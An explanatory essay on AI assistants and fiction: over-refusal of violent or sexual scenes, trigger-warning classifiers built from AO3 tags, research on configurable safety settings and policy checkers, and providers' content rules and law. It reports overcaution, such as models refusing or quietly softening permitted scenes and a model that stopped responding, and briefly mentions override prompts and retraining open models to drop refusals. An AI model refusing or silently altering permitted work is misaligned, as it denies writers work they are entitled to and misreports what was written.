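Writers whose subjects are abuse, war or minority sexuality have the most obvious reason to worry, because their themes overlap with the content that filters flag. The evidence that they fare worse is weak. In the television audit, the war genre had the largest association with flagging, about 42 percentage points, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Mahomed and colleagues also looked at identity tags and found that lesbian-related episodes scored higher for sexual content than gay or straight ones, but there were too few episodes to draw a conclusion.

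One of the comedians asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. Another said the model wouldn't write a monologue from an Asian woman's perspective but wrote one from a white man's. A third couldn't use "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other words. These reports suggest that filters meant to protect minorities can also hinder minority writers. However, they come from single sessions with models from 2023, and none of the newer studies described here repeats the comparison or separately examines people who write about abuse.

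Refusal may benefit some writers. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) showed 22 creative writers various refusals of innocuous requests, some of which asked the writer a question first. The results suggest that a refusal can encourage reflection if it suits the writer's preferences and the stage of her work. A writer might welcome an assistant that makes her plan her own plot, but that doesn't justify refusing to write the killing of a prisoner after she has decided that her novel needs it.

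### The case for refusing by default

A provider's needless refusals are less visible than its harmful outputs. If an assistant writes something vile, a screenshot can reach the news or a courtroom, whereas a novelist who gets a refusal usually rewords her request. Danaë Metaxa, one of the television researchers, told Penn Engineering that handling a subject like self-harm with care takes an enormous effort that isn't in a company's interest. This explains why companies refuse too much, but it is a weak justification, because the company avoids embarrassment by making the writer's work harder.

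Anthropic has a better argument for its filters on dangerous knowledge. It says it knew that its biology safeguards would block many legitimate users of Fable 5, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. It also says it gave the classifiers a wider "safety margin", so they block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. That is reasonable when a missed request could help someone build a weapon. A murder scene doesn't give anyone a comparable ability, so the argument doesn't justify refusing violent fiction in general. These filters will still block some harmless stories, as the narrative designers found, and more accurate classifiers would help more than a content setting would.

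A writer's motives matter much less when a scene contains nothing usable, and working instructions for a poison are dangerous whatever she had in mind. This weakens another argument providers can make, which is that they can't see what a user intends and that someone who wants such instructions can claim to be writing a thriller. AO3 hosts violent stories without needing to know why their authors wrote them.

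Intent matters more when the user may be the one at risk. An assistant can't be sure whether someone joking about suicide is a comedian at work or a person in danger. That uncertainty is a good reason to ask and to offer help, but the comedian whose model stopped responding got no useful answer, and a person in danger wouldn't have either.

Finally, a writer can use another tool. Eisner found that other models answered the puzzles that Anthropic's filters blocked, and Anthropic says that most blocked requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 may go to its next-most-capable model instead. For a short scene, switching may take a few minutes. A novelist halfway through a book has to give the new assistant her manuscript and notes, and may get prose that doesn't match the earlier chapters. If the first assistant softened her scenes without telling her, she may not realize she has a reason to switch. The availability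 of other tools also weakens the case for refusing, because if another assistant will readily write the same scene, refusal protects the company's reputation but does little to keep the scene from being written.

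## Classifiers that label stories and models that follow content settings

An assistant that labeled stories instead of refusing them would need a classifier that detects what a story contains, because no author fills in a warnings field for generated fiction. It would also need a model that writes or refuses a scene depending on the user's settings. Researchers have built early versions of both, and AO3's authors unintentionally supplied the training data for the classifiers.

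### Learning from authors' warnings

A classifier learns from labeled examples, and AO3 writers had already labeled millions of stories by choosing warnings for them. Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) collected 7.9 million works for *Bootstrapping a Violence Detector for FanFiction*, of which 571,525 carried the warning for graphic violence.

The researchers chose violent and nonviolent stories that contrasted clearly. The violent examples had the violence warning, and their other tags also appeared on other violent stories. The nonviolent examples had the label "No Archive Warnings Apply" and tags that violent stories seldom shared. The researchers didn't use stories with the opt-out label as nonviolent examples. This selection left out many borderline stories, so the test was probably easier than sorting a real archive.

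They compared a support vector machine (SVM) with BERT, a neural network. The SVM checks which common words and word pairs occur anywhere in a story and adds up their weights. BERT takes context into account, but it could process only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and half the stories were more than four times that long.

A classifier's precision is the share of the stories it flags that actually carry the warning, and its recall is the share of all stories with the warning that it flags. Researchers often combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

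The SVM got the highest F1, 0.798, with a precision of 0.774 and a recall of 0.825, on a set in which 40% of the stories were violent. When the researchers added nonviolent stories until 20% were violent, its precision fell to 0.617 and its F1 to 0.676. BERT got the lowest F1, 0.585, on that second set.

In a revised version of the study, Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues (2023) drew 10,000 violent and 10,000 nonviolent stories at random, and the SVM's F1 rose to 0.864. It again did slightly better than the neural networks, which were stronger on short stories but did not process the end of long ones. "Blood" counted most toward a violent label, followed by "dead", "kill" and "screams", and "kiss" counted most against it. These are sensible clues, but a program that relies on them could easily label a nonviolent hospital drama as violent.

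### Missed and false warnings per 1,000 stories

The F1 of 0.864 may overstate how useful the classifier would be on AO3, because half of the stories in the test were violent and the researchers put the share on AO3 at about 13%. The table applies the SVM's error rates to 1,000 stories with each mix, assuming that the rates for violent and nonviolent stories are the same in both.

| | Half violent, as in the test | 13% violent, as on AO3 |
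|---|---|---|
| Violent stories | 500 | 130 |
| Correct warnings | 434 | 113 |
| Missed warnings | 66 | 17 |
| False warnings | 71 | 123 |
| Precision | 86% | 48% |
| Recall | 87% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The classifier mistakenly flags about 14% of nonviolent stories. Because AO3 has far more nonviolent stories than violent ones, more than half of the classifier's warnings there would be false. A reader who excluded every flagged story would lose 123 acceptable ones and still see 17 violent ones. For a rarer subject, precision would be even lower at the same error rates. If only 10 stories in 1,000 contained the subject, the classifier would find about nine of them and flag about 140 others.

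Whoever runs the classifier can change the score threshold at which it gives a warning. Lowering the threshold catches some of the 17 missed stories but also causes more false warnings.

### From one warning to 36

In *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (2023), Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues also turned free-form tags into training data to cover subjects without a compulsory warning. They condensed warning lists from eight universities into 36 categories, which Kovacs and colleagues later used in their study of kudos.

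The hard part was connecting AO3's tags to the categories. The researchers sorted the 2,000 most common tags by hand, which covered 52% of all tag uses. For most of the rest, they relied on the links made by AO3's tag wranglers. When they marked "Abuse" as a warning, all its synonyms and narrower tags got the same mark, unless the researchers noticed one that didn't fit and cut the link. This let them interpret 41 million of the 53 million tag uses, and the automatic decisions agreed with hand-sorted samples about 95% of the time. The method doesn't cover one-off remarks, because wranglers hadn't linked those to anything.

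The resulting dataset has 1,092,322 works. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.52, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.40, when the researchers pooled all its decisions. For every 1,000 warnings that authors had given, it would reproduce 400, miss 600 and add about 156 others. Wiegmann and colleagues consider missed warnings more harmful than superfluous ones, so having higher precision than recall is the wrong balance for this purpose.

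The average also hides large differences between subjects. F1 was about 0.88 for pornography, the most common category, and between 0 and 0.2 for the rarest, many of which concern discrimination. Racism was among the subjects these classifiers handled worst, even though readers who want to avoid it would benefit most from an automatic label, since AO3 has no compulsory warning for it.

Merging the 36 categories into seven broad ones raised F1 to 0.66. But a broad label such as "Aggression" covers violence, death, kidnapping and war, so a reader who wants to avoid only stories about death would have to skip stories about the other three too.

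Every story in the dataset has at least one warning, because the researchers removed those without any. The classifier therefore never processed a harmless story, and its precision on a full archive could well be lower. These figures also measure agreement with authors' tags, as the description of *PAN23 Trigger Detection*, a dataset for a 2023 competition on the same task, makes explicit. If an author forgot to tag a murder and the classifier found it, the test would count a correct warning as false.

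Ratings have the same limitation. *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction* (2022) used AO3's ratings as training labels, although authors decide for themselves what separates Mature from Explicit.

### Disagreement over single passages

A warning on a whole story doesn't show which passage prompted it. *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could identify such passages, using 4,135 five-sentence excerpts from AO3 stories. Each excerpt went to three annotators, who decided whether it needed a particular warning, such as death, war or racism. They were instructed to imagine a reader who had suffered from that subject and wanted to know in advance.

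The annotators often disagreed. At least one wanted a warning on 1,901 passages, but all three wanted it on only 353 of those, or 19%. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. Some were more sensitive than others. One marked 9% of the passages about violence, and the other two marked 25% each. The three agreed most on very graphic descriptions and slurs, and least on fantasy settings and passing mentions.

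The classifiers, which included GPT-4, mostly scored between 60% and 70% on test sets where guessing would get half right. The best one for each warning usually reached 70% to 80%. The classifiers made more errors where the annotators had disagreed.

These studies date from 2022 to 2024, and none of them tested a current model on complete stories. Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so they don't have the limitation that let a word-counting program beat BERT. They should be considerably better at recognizing what happens in a story, but that won't settle whether a brief mention of a dead body calls for a warning.

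There are two ways to decide when a label applies. One is to write a stricter definition, as AO3's committee does for its four warnings. A public archive needs this because thousands of readers see the same label. The other way is to let each user choose how sensitive the labels should be. A private assistant can do this because it has one reader, who could ask for a warning about every mention of death or only about graphic ones.

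### When a story outgrows its label

Many people write stories with an assistant in turns, adding a few lines and letting it continue. A label that was accurate when the product attached it can become wrong as the story develops. Suppose a story begins with two smugglers sharing supper, and a classifier correctly finds nothing to warn about. There is an ambush in the fifteenth turn, and one smuggler tortures a captive in the thirtieth.

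An AO3 author who posts weekly chapters has a similar problem, but she usually knows where her plot is going. A story written with an assistant depends on what the user types next, so the product has to recheck the story after every turn.

Checking only the newest passage takes little compute but misses content whose meaning depends on earlier events. A sentence in which a character keeps her promise to the captain may describe a murder, if the promise was to kill someone. A classifier can detect this only if its input includes the earlier turns.

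False alarms also accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless story of 40 turns has a 33% chance of at least one false warning. A label covering the whole story would then stay wrong. To prevent this, a slower, more accurate model could check each flagged passage in context before the label changes.

The product could avoid all this by labeling every story with the strongest content the user's settings allow. Such a label would rarely be too mild, but it would be about as uninformative as AO3's opt-out.

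### Training a model to follow a written setting

A label is useful only if the model writes the scene. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained a model to change what it refuses according to a written description called a safety configuration. An authorized user writes the configuration, the provider reviews it, and the model receives it in its system prompt.

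One of the paper's configurations is for a company that makes video games. It allows fights and wars with blood and dead bodies but excludes severed limbs. Another is for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions and excludes alcohol. Under this configuration, the trained model responded to a request for a story about someone who opens a bar by writing about a woman who serves juice, coffee and tea.

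The training data came from about 40,000 requests, both harmless and risky. Zhang and colleagues sorted the risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. They then paired each request with four configurations, including one that allowed no risky content and one that allowed everything the request called for and more.

For each pair, GPT-4o and a version of it with its safety training removed wrote several replies. Other AI models judged each reply, which collected penalties as follows:

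- a small penalty for each category of risky content that the configuration allows
- a medium penalty for not answering the request
- a large penalty for each category of risky content that the configuration forbids

Suppose the configuration allows violence but not sexual content, and the user asks for a story about the killing of a prisoner. A reply that describes the killing gets the small penalty, while a refusal gets the medium one. A reply that adds a sexual assault gets both the small and the large penalty, so it ranks below the refusal. The researchers assembled 122,000 pairs of a better and a worse reply. They first trained the model to imitate the better replies, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

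The small penalty may have the unwanted side effect of teaching the model to soften scenes that the user has explicitly allowed. If one reply shows the killing and another moves it offstage, and the judge accepts both as answers, the offstage version ranks first because it has no penalty. A provider training a model for novelists might want to remove that penalty.

### A score for helpfulness within the rules

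To compare models, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure that would penalize both needless refusals and violations. They gave each reply a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1, and a compliance score *f* of +1 if it obeyed the configuration and −1 if it didn't. The overall score is the average of the products:

Score = (*h*₁*f*₁ + *h*₂*f*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*f*ₙ) / *n*

Here is an invented example with four requests, under a configuration that allows violence but not explicit sex:

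| Request | Reply | *h* | *f* | *h* × *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The killing of a prisoner | Written in full | 1.0 | +1 | 1.0 |
| A battle | Written, but vaguely | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |
| An ambush | Refused | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| An explicit sex scene | Written | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |

The products add up to 0.7, so the score is 0.7 / 4 = 0.175. If the model had refused the sex scene, the score would have been 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and a helpful model that ignores the configuration can score below 0. Even an ideal model usually scores below 1, because the best reply to a forbidden request is often a refusal, which adds 0 to the total.

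The main test had 3,200 requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after they trained it. Both versions received the configuration, and the untrained version also received five examples of how to follow it.

| Model and configurations | Score | Helpful and compliant | Helpful but in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, familiar configurations | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
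| Trained, familiar configurations | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Untrained, new configurations | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained, new configurations | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The trained model gave nearly twice as many useful replies that obeyed the rules as the untrained model did, and the benefit extended to configurations with kinds of risk it hadn't trained on. But it also broke the rules nearly three times as often. The untrained model rarely broke them, largely because it refused so many requests.

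In a separate test, people judged replies to 200 requests under five realistic configurations, including the game company's. The trained model's replies were helpful and followed the rules 77% of the time, and were helpful but broke the rules 8% of the time. The model still made mistakes when a configuration allowed only part of a request. Novelists will often make such requests, for example when they want detail in a battle but not in a love scene.

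Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it controllable. When GPT-4o without its safety training received the same configurations, about 24% of its replies were helpful but violated them. An uncensored model would write the novelist's killing scene, but it would often include something she had told it to leave out.

### A simpler switch

Gallego (2024) used a simpler method in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*. He started with pairs of replies to the same request, one uncensored and one revised to be harmless. He labeled the revised reply as better when the system prompt asked for harmlessness, and the uncensored reply as better when the system prompt described an uncensored assistant. Training on each pair under both prompts taught the model to choose its reply according to the system prompt.

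After ordinary safety training, which used only the harmless prompt, a model called SOLAR always followed the safe setting and never followed the uncensored one. After Gallego's training, it always followed the safe setting and followed the uncensored one 96% of the time. This is good evidence that a permission works only if the model has been trained to follow it.

Gallego's method has only two settings, and he leaves finer control to future work. A novelist who wants violence but no sexual content can't specify that with two settings. His test also consisted of harmful requests, so "uncensored" included help that no fiction setting needs to allow. Written configurations are harder to train for, but they suit stories much better.

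### Checking a text against a written policy

Both training methods leave some violations, so a product also needs a classifier to compare each draft with the user's settings. The AO3 classifiers can't do this, because the meanings of their categories were fixed in training. A more flexible checker reads the rules as text along with the draft. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tested this ability with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies.

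The task is to list exactly which rules a conversation breaks. At the first level, each rule stands alone. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites the policies in invented terminology so that models can't rely on familiar ideas about safety. The table shows how often each model produced a completely correct list.

| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terminology |
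|---|---|---|---|
| Average rules per policy | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures probably understate how well the models would check fiction. A typical conversation breaks about six rules, and a list with even one mistake counts as wrong. Of all the rules that GPT-5.5 or the answer key listed at the first level, only about 10% appeared on just one of the two lists. A settings page for fiction might contain ten separate rules in ordinary language, which is closest to that first level. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table.

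For fiction, the kinds of mistakes are more worrying than the totals. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. Fiction is full of attributed statements, so a checker that makes this mistake could flag a villain's racist speech as the assistant's opinion, or a character's refusal to commit a crime as approval of the crime.

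GPT-5.5 also refused to check 7.9% of the cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. The researchers left those cases out of the scores, but a product that replaces refusals with labels has to handle cases where the checker itself refuses.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model designed to check text against written policies, did far better on rules with exceptions when it was asked about one rule at a time. Part of the gain came because the researchers had arranged the relevant rules for it in advance. The practical lesson for a fiction product is to write short, independent rules and avoid settings such as "no gore, except in war stories unless the victim is a child".

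Even a very good checker will make mistakes. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that for some policies, including certain idealized ones about an output's truth or effects, no program can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. The proof has little bearing on a single chapter, because exact enforcement remains possible in principle for texts of limited length, and it doesn't show how often errors occur in practice. Still, they usefully recommend that a policy state which errors it tolerates and how often, which is more honest than promising that forbidden content will never appear.

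### Steering a scene while the model writes it

Blocking a finished chapter is wasteful if the model could have avoided the problem while writing. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that intervenes at each token. A classifier uses the unfinished text to estimate the chance that the complete text will be safe, and the model may choose only tokens that keep this chance at or above a threshold *c*.

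A higher threshold prevents more violations but also alters more texts that would have been fine anyway. The researchers prove an upper limit on the share of acceptable texts that the method changes. If a share *p* of the model's drafts would be acceptable for every request, the limit is

*c* / (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, the method changes at most 11% of the acceptable drafts. With *c* = 0.2, it changes at most 2.8%. The formula assumes the estimated chances are exactly right. Because real estimates aren't, the researchers also describe a way to tune the threshold on texts already known to be acceptable.

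This kind of steering can soften a scene without the novelist knowing, so a product that uses it should record when the threshold has excluded words and tell the novelist.

A long story can also outweigh the user's content settings. An ordinary model receives the settings and the story as one stream of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. After thousands of words of brutality, the most likely continuation is more brutality, even if a short instruction at the top rules it out. A long, gentle opening can likewise make the model less likely to write a violent turn that the user wants.

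*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MANCELLE-3B, a small model released in November that keeps instructions separate from the text. One part of the model reads 844 control signals, and another consults that part as it writes. Nothing in the text can change the signals. Each signal stands for a group of related features that a passage may have, and a user can ask for more or less of each group. The model learned to depend on the signals from the start of its training, when they gave it information about the next passage that the earlier text didn't.

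MANCELLE-3B was easier to steer than a comparable open model, Pythia, and about as easy to steer as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained on more than 20 times as much text. It also resisted prompts written to override the steering much better than either model. The results are promising for long stories, because neither the plot nor the user's own lines could gradually undo a setting. But MANCELLE-3B is far smaller than a commercial assistant, and a provider would have to train a new model this way from scratch. The researchers were also studying control in general, not ratings or warnings for fiction.

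### A design in five steps

Together, these parts make a product that sets limits and writes, checks, labels and displays a story. The novelist from the beginning, for example, wants the killing of the prisoner described directly but doesn't want sexual violence in her book.

She starts by choosing a level for each of a few themes. The product turns her choices into short written rules, with definitions as concrete as the game company's line about severed limbs. This step fails if a setting is vague, since the model may interpret "graphic" differently than she does. It also fails if the model treats a permission as a request. "Graphic violence allowed" should let the model write graphic violence when the story needs it, without requiring it in every chapter.

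The model then writes the scene with those rules in its instructions. It may still refuse, soften the killing, include something she excluded, or drift from the settings as the book gets longer. Better training reduces these failures, but in the 2024 tests 5% to 8% of replies were helpful but broke the rules, which is too many for a product to go without a check.

A separate classifier next compares the draft with each of her rules in turn, using enough of the earlier story to understand it. It has to apply her settings, not a general list of forbidden themes. If the draft breaks a rule, the product can have the model revise it, then tell her what changed. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues tried a cruder version, in which their trained model judged its own replies and replaced any violation it found with a refusal. Helpful replies that broke the rules fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, but helpful replies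 that followed them also fell, from 52.0% to 45.5%. The check lost about three good replies for every bad one it stopped. A more accurate checker could stop more of the bad replies while losing far fewer good ones.

The same classifier can label the finished scene, but it should use a lower threshold for labeling than for blocking. If it's 40% sure that a scene contains graphic violence, adding a label barely affects the novelist, whereas blocking the scene would deprive her of the chapter. Wiegmann and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2024 study, where one annotator's vote is enough to count a passage as positive for warnings, but requiring two or three is more suitable for moderation. A provider that reuses its blocking threshold for labels will miss many scenes that a cautious reader would want to know about. The threshold shouldn't be very low either, because readers soon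 ignore a label that appears on everything.

Finally, the product selects which labels to show and when. While the novelist is writing, it can label only the content she didn't ask for, leaving out the violence she requested, and then attach the full set of labels when she shares the chapter. The main weakness is timing. Assistants usually display text as they write it, so a label based on the finished scene appears after the user has read the content it describes. The product can delay the text for a few seconds, or show a provisional label based on her request and correct it afterwards.

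In a private conversation, only the user can report a bad label, so the product should let her correct it with one click. Her corrections would also show how sensitive she wants the labels to be, which no training set can supply in advance. The studies described here test parts of this design separately, and none measures how often all five steps would succeed on the same story.

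## Who can change a content setting, and what no setting allows

A novelist can turn on graphic violence in her account preferences only if the product's operator offers that setting, and the operator can offer it only if the model's provider allows it. All three have to obey the law. Each of them can narrow what the level above permits but can't widen it. An app for romance writers, for example, can't include explicit scenes if the provider bans them.

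A *fixed limit* is a prohibition that neither the operator nor the user can switch off. Some follow from law. Others reflect a provider's own judgment, so one provider may ban a theme that another offers as a setting.

### Written sexual fiction in American, Canadian and Australian law

Violence alone rarely makes a story illegal in the United States, Canada or Australia. Their laws on sexual fiction differ, especially when a character is under 18.

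US federal law has no special category for written stories of that kind, so they are illegal only if they are obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex by community standards, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show minors, partly because making them harmed no child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene drawings and cartoons, which doesn't cover text.

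AO3 wrote its terms to comply with US law as it applies in Manhattan. The stories it allows about sexual crimes are generally legal there unless they are obscene. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld convictions over written stories about child sexual abuse that a man had published on a paid website.

Canada's Criminal Code treats some writing as child sexual abuse material even if every character is invented. It covers text that advocates illegal sexual activity with someone under 18, and text that mainly describes such activity for a sexual purpose. Authors have a defense if their work serves a legitimate artistic purpose and poses no undue risk of harm to minors. Prosecutors charged the Quebec novelist Yvan Godbout over a scene of abuse in a horror novel. A judge acquitted him in 2020 and found parts of the law unconstitutional.

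In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court also exempted material that a person creates alone and keeps solely for private use. A story written with an AI assistant may not qualify, because the user didn't write it alone and the company usually has a copy.

Australia's federal Criminal Code also covers text. Its definition of child abuse material includes a description of someone who is, or is implied to be, under 18 and engaged in sexual activity, if reasonable people would find the material offensive in all the circumstances. Literary merit is one factor in judging whether it is offensive, whereas under the American test, serious literary value is enough to show that a work isn't obscene.

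AO3 tells readers abroad that they are responsible for following their own laws. It advises them to watch the ratings and warnings if some works would be illegal for them to access, so labels can help them avoid breaking the law. An AI provider can't shift responsibility to readers as easily, because its own system writes the story. A single worldwide rule is simpler to run. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of jurisdiction.

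### OpenAI's two sets of rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, set out what customers may not do with its services. The Model Spec, a separate document, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganized it around five values on October 29. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

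The reorganization kept the layers of permission. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Working from a comparison of the old and new texts, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found this hierarchy, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, essentially unchanged.

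The Spec's rules differ in how easily they can be overridden. Root-level rules can come only from the Spec itself, and neither context nor anyone at a lower level can override them. A user can override a user-level principle by explicitly asking. A guideline is a weaker default that context alone can override. If a preference for gentle language were a guideline, for example, a novelist's bleak manuscript might be enough to change it.

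OpenAI has loosened its rules on sexual content since the first Spec in May 2024, which barred models from responding with "not safe for work" material. OpenAI said at the time that it was exploring whether it could allow such material in age-appropriate contexts. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, objected in its *Rapid Assessment Report* (2024), citing OpenAI's earlier commitment to child-safety principles. OpenAI's plan concerned adults, so the strength of that objection depends on how well a company can tell adults from children.

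In February 2025, OpenAI revised the Spec so that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited", a line Wilkins quotes in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. Other erotica and gore became "sensitive" content, which the model could write in appropriate contexts, including creative work. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 Spec similar in practice to its predecessor and reports that its red lines haven't changed.

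OpenAI's usage policies contain no general ban on sexual fiction for adults, but that doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will write it. The policies are also unclear about fiction that depicts rape. They ban using OpenAI's services for "terrorism or violence", which must refer to real violence, since otherwise the ban would cover war novels. The same list includes "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". If that also refers to real victims, a novelist may write about a rape, but someone training a cautious classifier could easily read it as a ban on the subject. OpenAI should say whether it applies to fiction.

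OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that one section of the 2025 version was meant to cover every reason for its models to refuse a user or developer. In principle, a writer could therefore check a refusal against the published reasons and call it over-refusal if none applied, though this is harder if the reasons are broad. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have obvious answers and don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases.

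OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is a legitimate aim for a business, but labeling a story for readers does little to serve it, because a newspaper can quote a labeled story as easily as an unlabeled one.

### Anthropic's stricter rule on sex

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and judgment it wants its model Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts this focus on character with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. But much as in the Spec, operators can adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's bounds, and users can adjust them further within what operators allow. The constitution describes refusing to engage with fiction as overcautious. It also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, including generating child sexual abuse material.

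Anthropic applies the main prohibitions in its Usage Policy to all users and defines "users" to include developers, businesses and their customers, so an operator can't lift those prohibitions for a novelist.

Under the policy, customers may not "promote, trivialize, or glorify" graphic violence, gore or sexual violence. A writer can depict a massacre without doing any of these, although a dark comedy might trivialize one and a war epic might glorify it. The rule on sexually explicit content is stricter. Customers may not "depict or request" sex acts, whatever the author's attitude toward them. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed fiction from its rule against impersonation, but not from its rule on explicit sex.

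| Theme in fiction | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | Allowed in suitable contexts; operators and users can exclude it | Allowed unless it promotes, trivializes or glorifies violence; operators and users can exclude it |
| Explicit sex between adults | No general ban in the usage policies; depends on context and product | Banned; no operator or user can allow it |
| Suicide and self-harm | No promotion or facilitation | No promotion, facilitation or glamorizing |
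| Sexualization of minors | Banned; no operator or user can allow it | Banned; no operator or user can allow it |

Both companies make exceptions to their rules, but none is designed for novelists. OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for particular partners where it sees a benefit to society. Anthropic can tailor restrictions for some government customers, and it lets security and life-science specialists apply for adjusted safeguards. It also notes that a block from its real-time filters doesn't by itself mean that the user broke the policy.

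### A provider with looser rules

xAI, the developer of Grok, has allowed considerably more. In January 2026, its published instructions for Grok told the model that it had no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. The company still banned the sexualization of children and pornographic depictions of real people's likenesses. A novelist could therefore use Grok for an explicit scene between invented adults that Anthropic bans for everyone.

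This shows that Anthropic's ban on explicit sex is the company's choice. Anthropic may have good reasons for the ban, including the difficulty of keeping explicit material from children, but a label or setting could technically replace it for adults.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, further weaken the provider's control. Someone who runs a model on her own computer can retrain it to stop refusing, and the provider can't switch the model off. A license may still forbid certain uses, but the law is the main remaining limit on a private user.

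### Where a product stores the setting

If a product adds the novelist's choices to the operator's instructions, the model may treat those choices as the operator's rules. She could then change them on the preferences page but not by asking in the chat. If the product presents them as her own instructions, she can change them in either place.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz summarizes how the February 2025 version resolved conflicts within a single layer. Explicit instructions took priority over implicit ones, and if that didn't settle the conflict, later instructions took priority over earlier ones. Suppose the novelist excluded sexual violence from her book in March and explicitly asks for such a scene in June. The June request takes priority, provided that both instructions count as hers. If she only says that the next chapter should be "much darker", her explicit exclusion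 still applies.

That is sensible for someone who has changed her mind about a plot. It is less suitable for someone who excluded a theme because it distresses her and wanted the exclusion to hold even on a bad night. According to Mowshowitz, under the 2026 Spec the model should check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection. A product could therefore ask her once whether to lift the exclusion for this scene or for the whole book. Asking before every scene would amount to another form of refusal.

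The 2026 Spec also contains new guidance on context, including memories of earlier conversations. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should use this history to adjust its replies without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request. For example, if a user previously asked for a violent thriller, the model shouldn't add a murder to a bedtime story she requests for her son. Memory is a poor substitute for a content setting because the user may not know what the model has inferred and so can't correct it.

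### AI Dungeon's filter

A 2021 dispute over the text game AI Dungeon showed what can happen when a provider's limits apply to private stories. Players typed what their characters did, and OpenAI's GPT-3 model continued the adventure. OpenAI told Latitude, the small Utah company that operated the game, that some players were generating sexual stories involving children, and asked the company to act.

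In April, Latitude began testing a filter meant to detect sexual content involving minors, but it also blocked players' harmless stories. Wired reported that a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger it, presumably because the filter treated the number as a child's age.

Players were even angrier about privacy. Latitude said its staff might read stories the filter had flagged, including unpublished ones. Around the same time, a security researcher reported a flaw that had let him access players' stories. According to Wired, he examined 188,000 adventures and found sexually explicit words in nearly a third. Many people had evidently treated the game as a private place to write.

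A filter for a rare violation can flag far more innocent stories than guilty ones. Suppose one story in 10,000 breaks the rule, and the filter catches it but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. A reviewer then has to read 51 stories out of every 10,000, and 50 of them are innocent. Without a reviewer, the company might ban everyone whose story was flagged. Human review protects users from unfair penalties but gives staff access to their private writing.

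Later that year, Latitude stopped flagging, suspending or banning people over unpublished single-player stories. Instead it relied on automatic barriers, which it called "walls", to stop the model from generating a narrow range of content. Published stories still had to follow community rules. A false alarm now blocked a passage, but it no longer led to a stranger reading the player's draft or put her account at risk.

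In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI says that trained experts review content on its services only when a classifier flags potential abuse, and that it bans accounts that try to get the model to write sexual stories about minors. It also notifies developers whose users try to generate or upload child sexual abuse material, gives them a chance to ban the user, and bans developers who don't fix a persistent problem.

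OpenAI has a stronger reason for this than Latitude's players may have recognized, because some of the cases it detects involve real victims. But a writer falsely flagged for a story faces a much more serious accusation than one flagged for a battle scene that is too violent, so the appeals OpenAI allows are essential. When the only evidence is ambiguous fiction, a warning and a chance to explain would also be fairer than an immediate ban.

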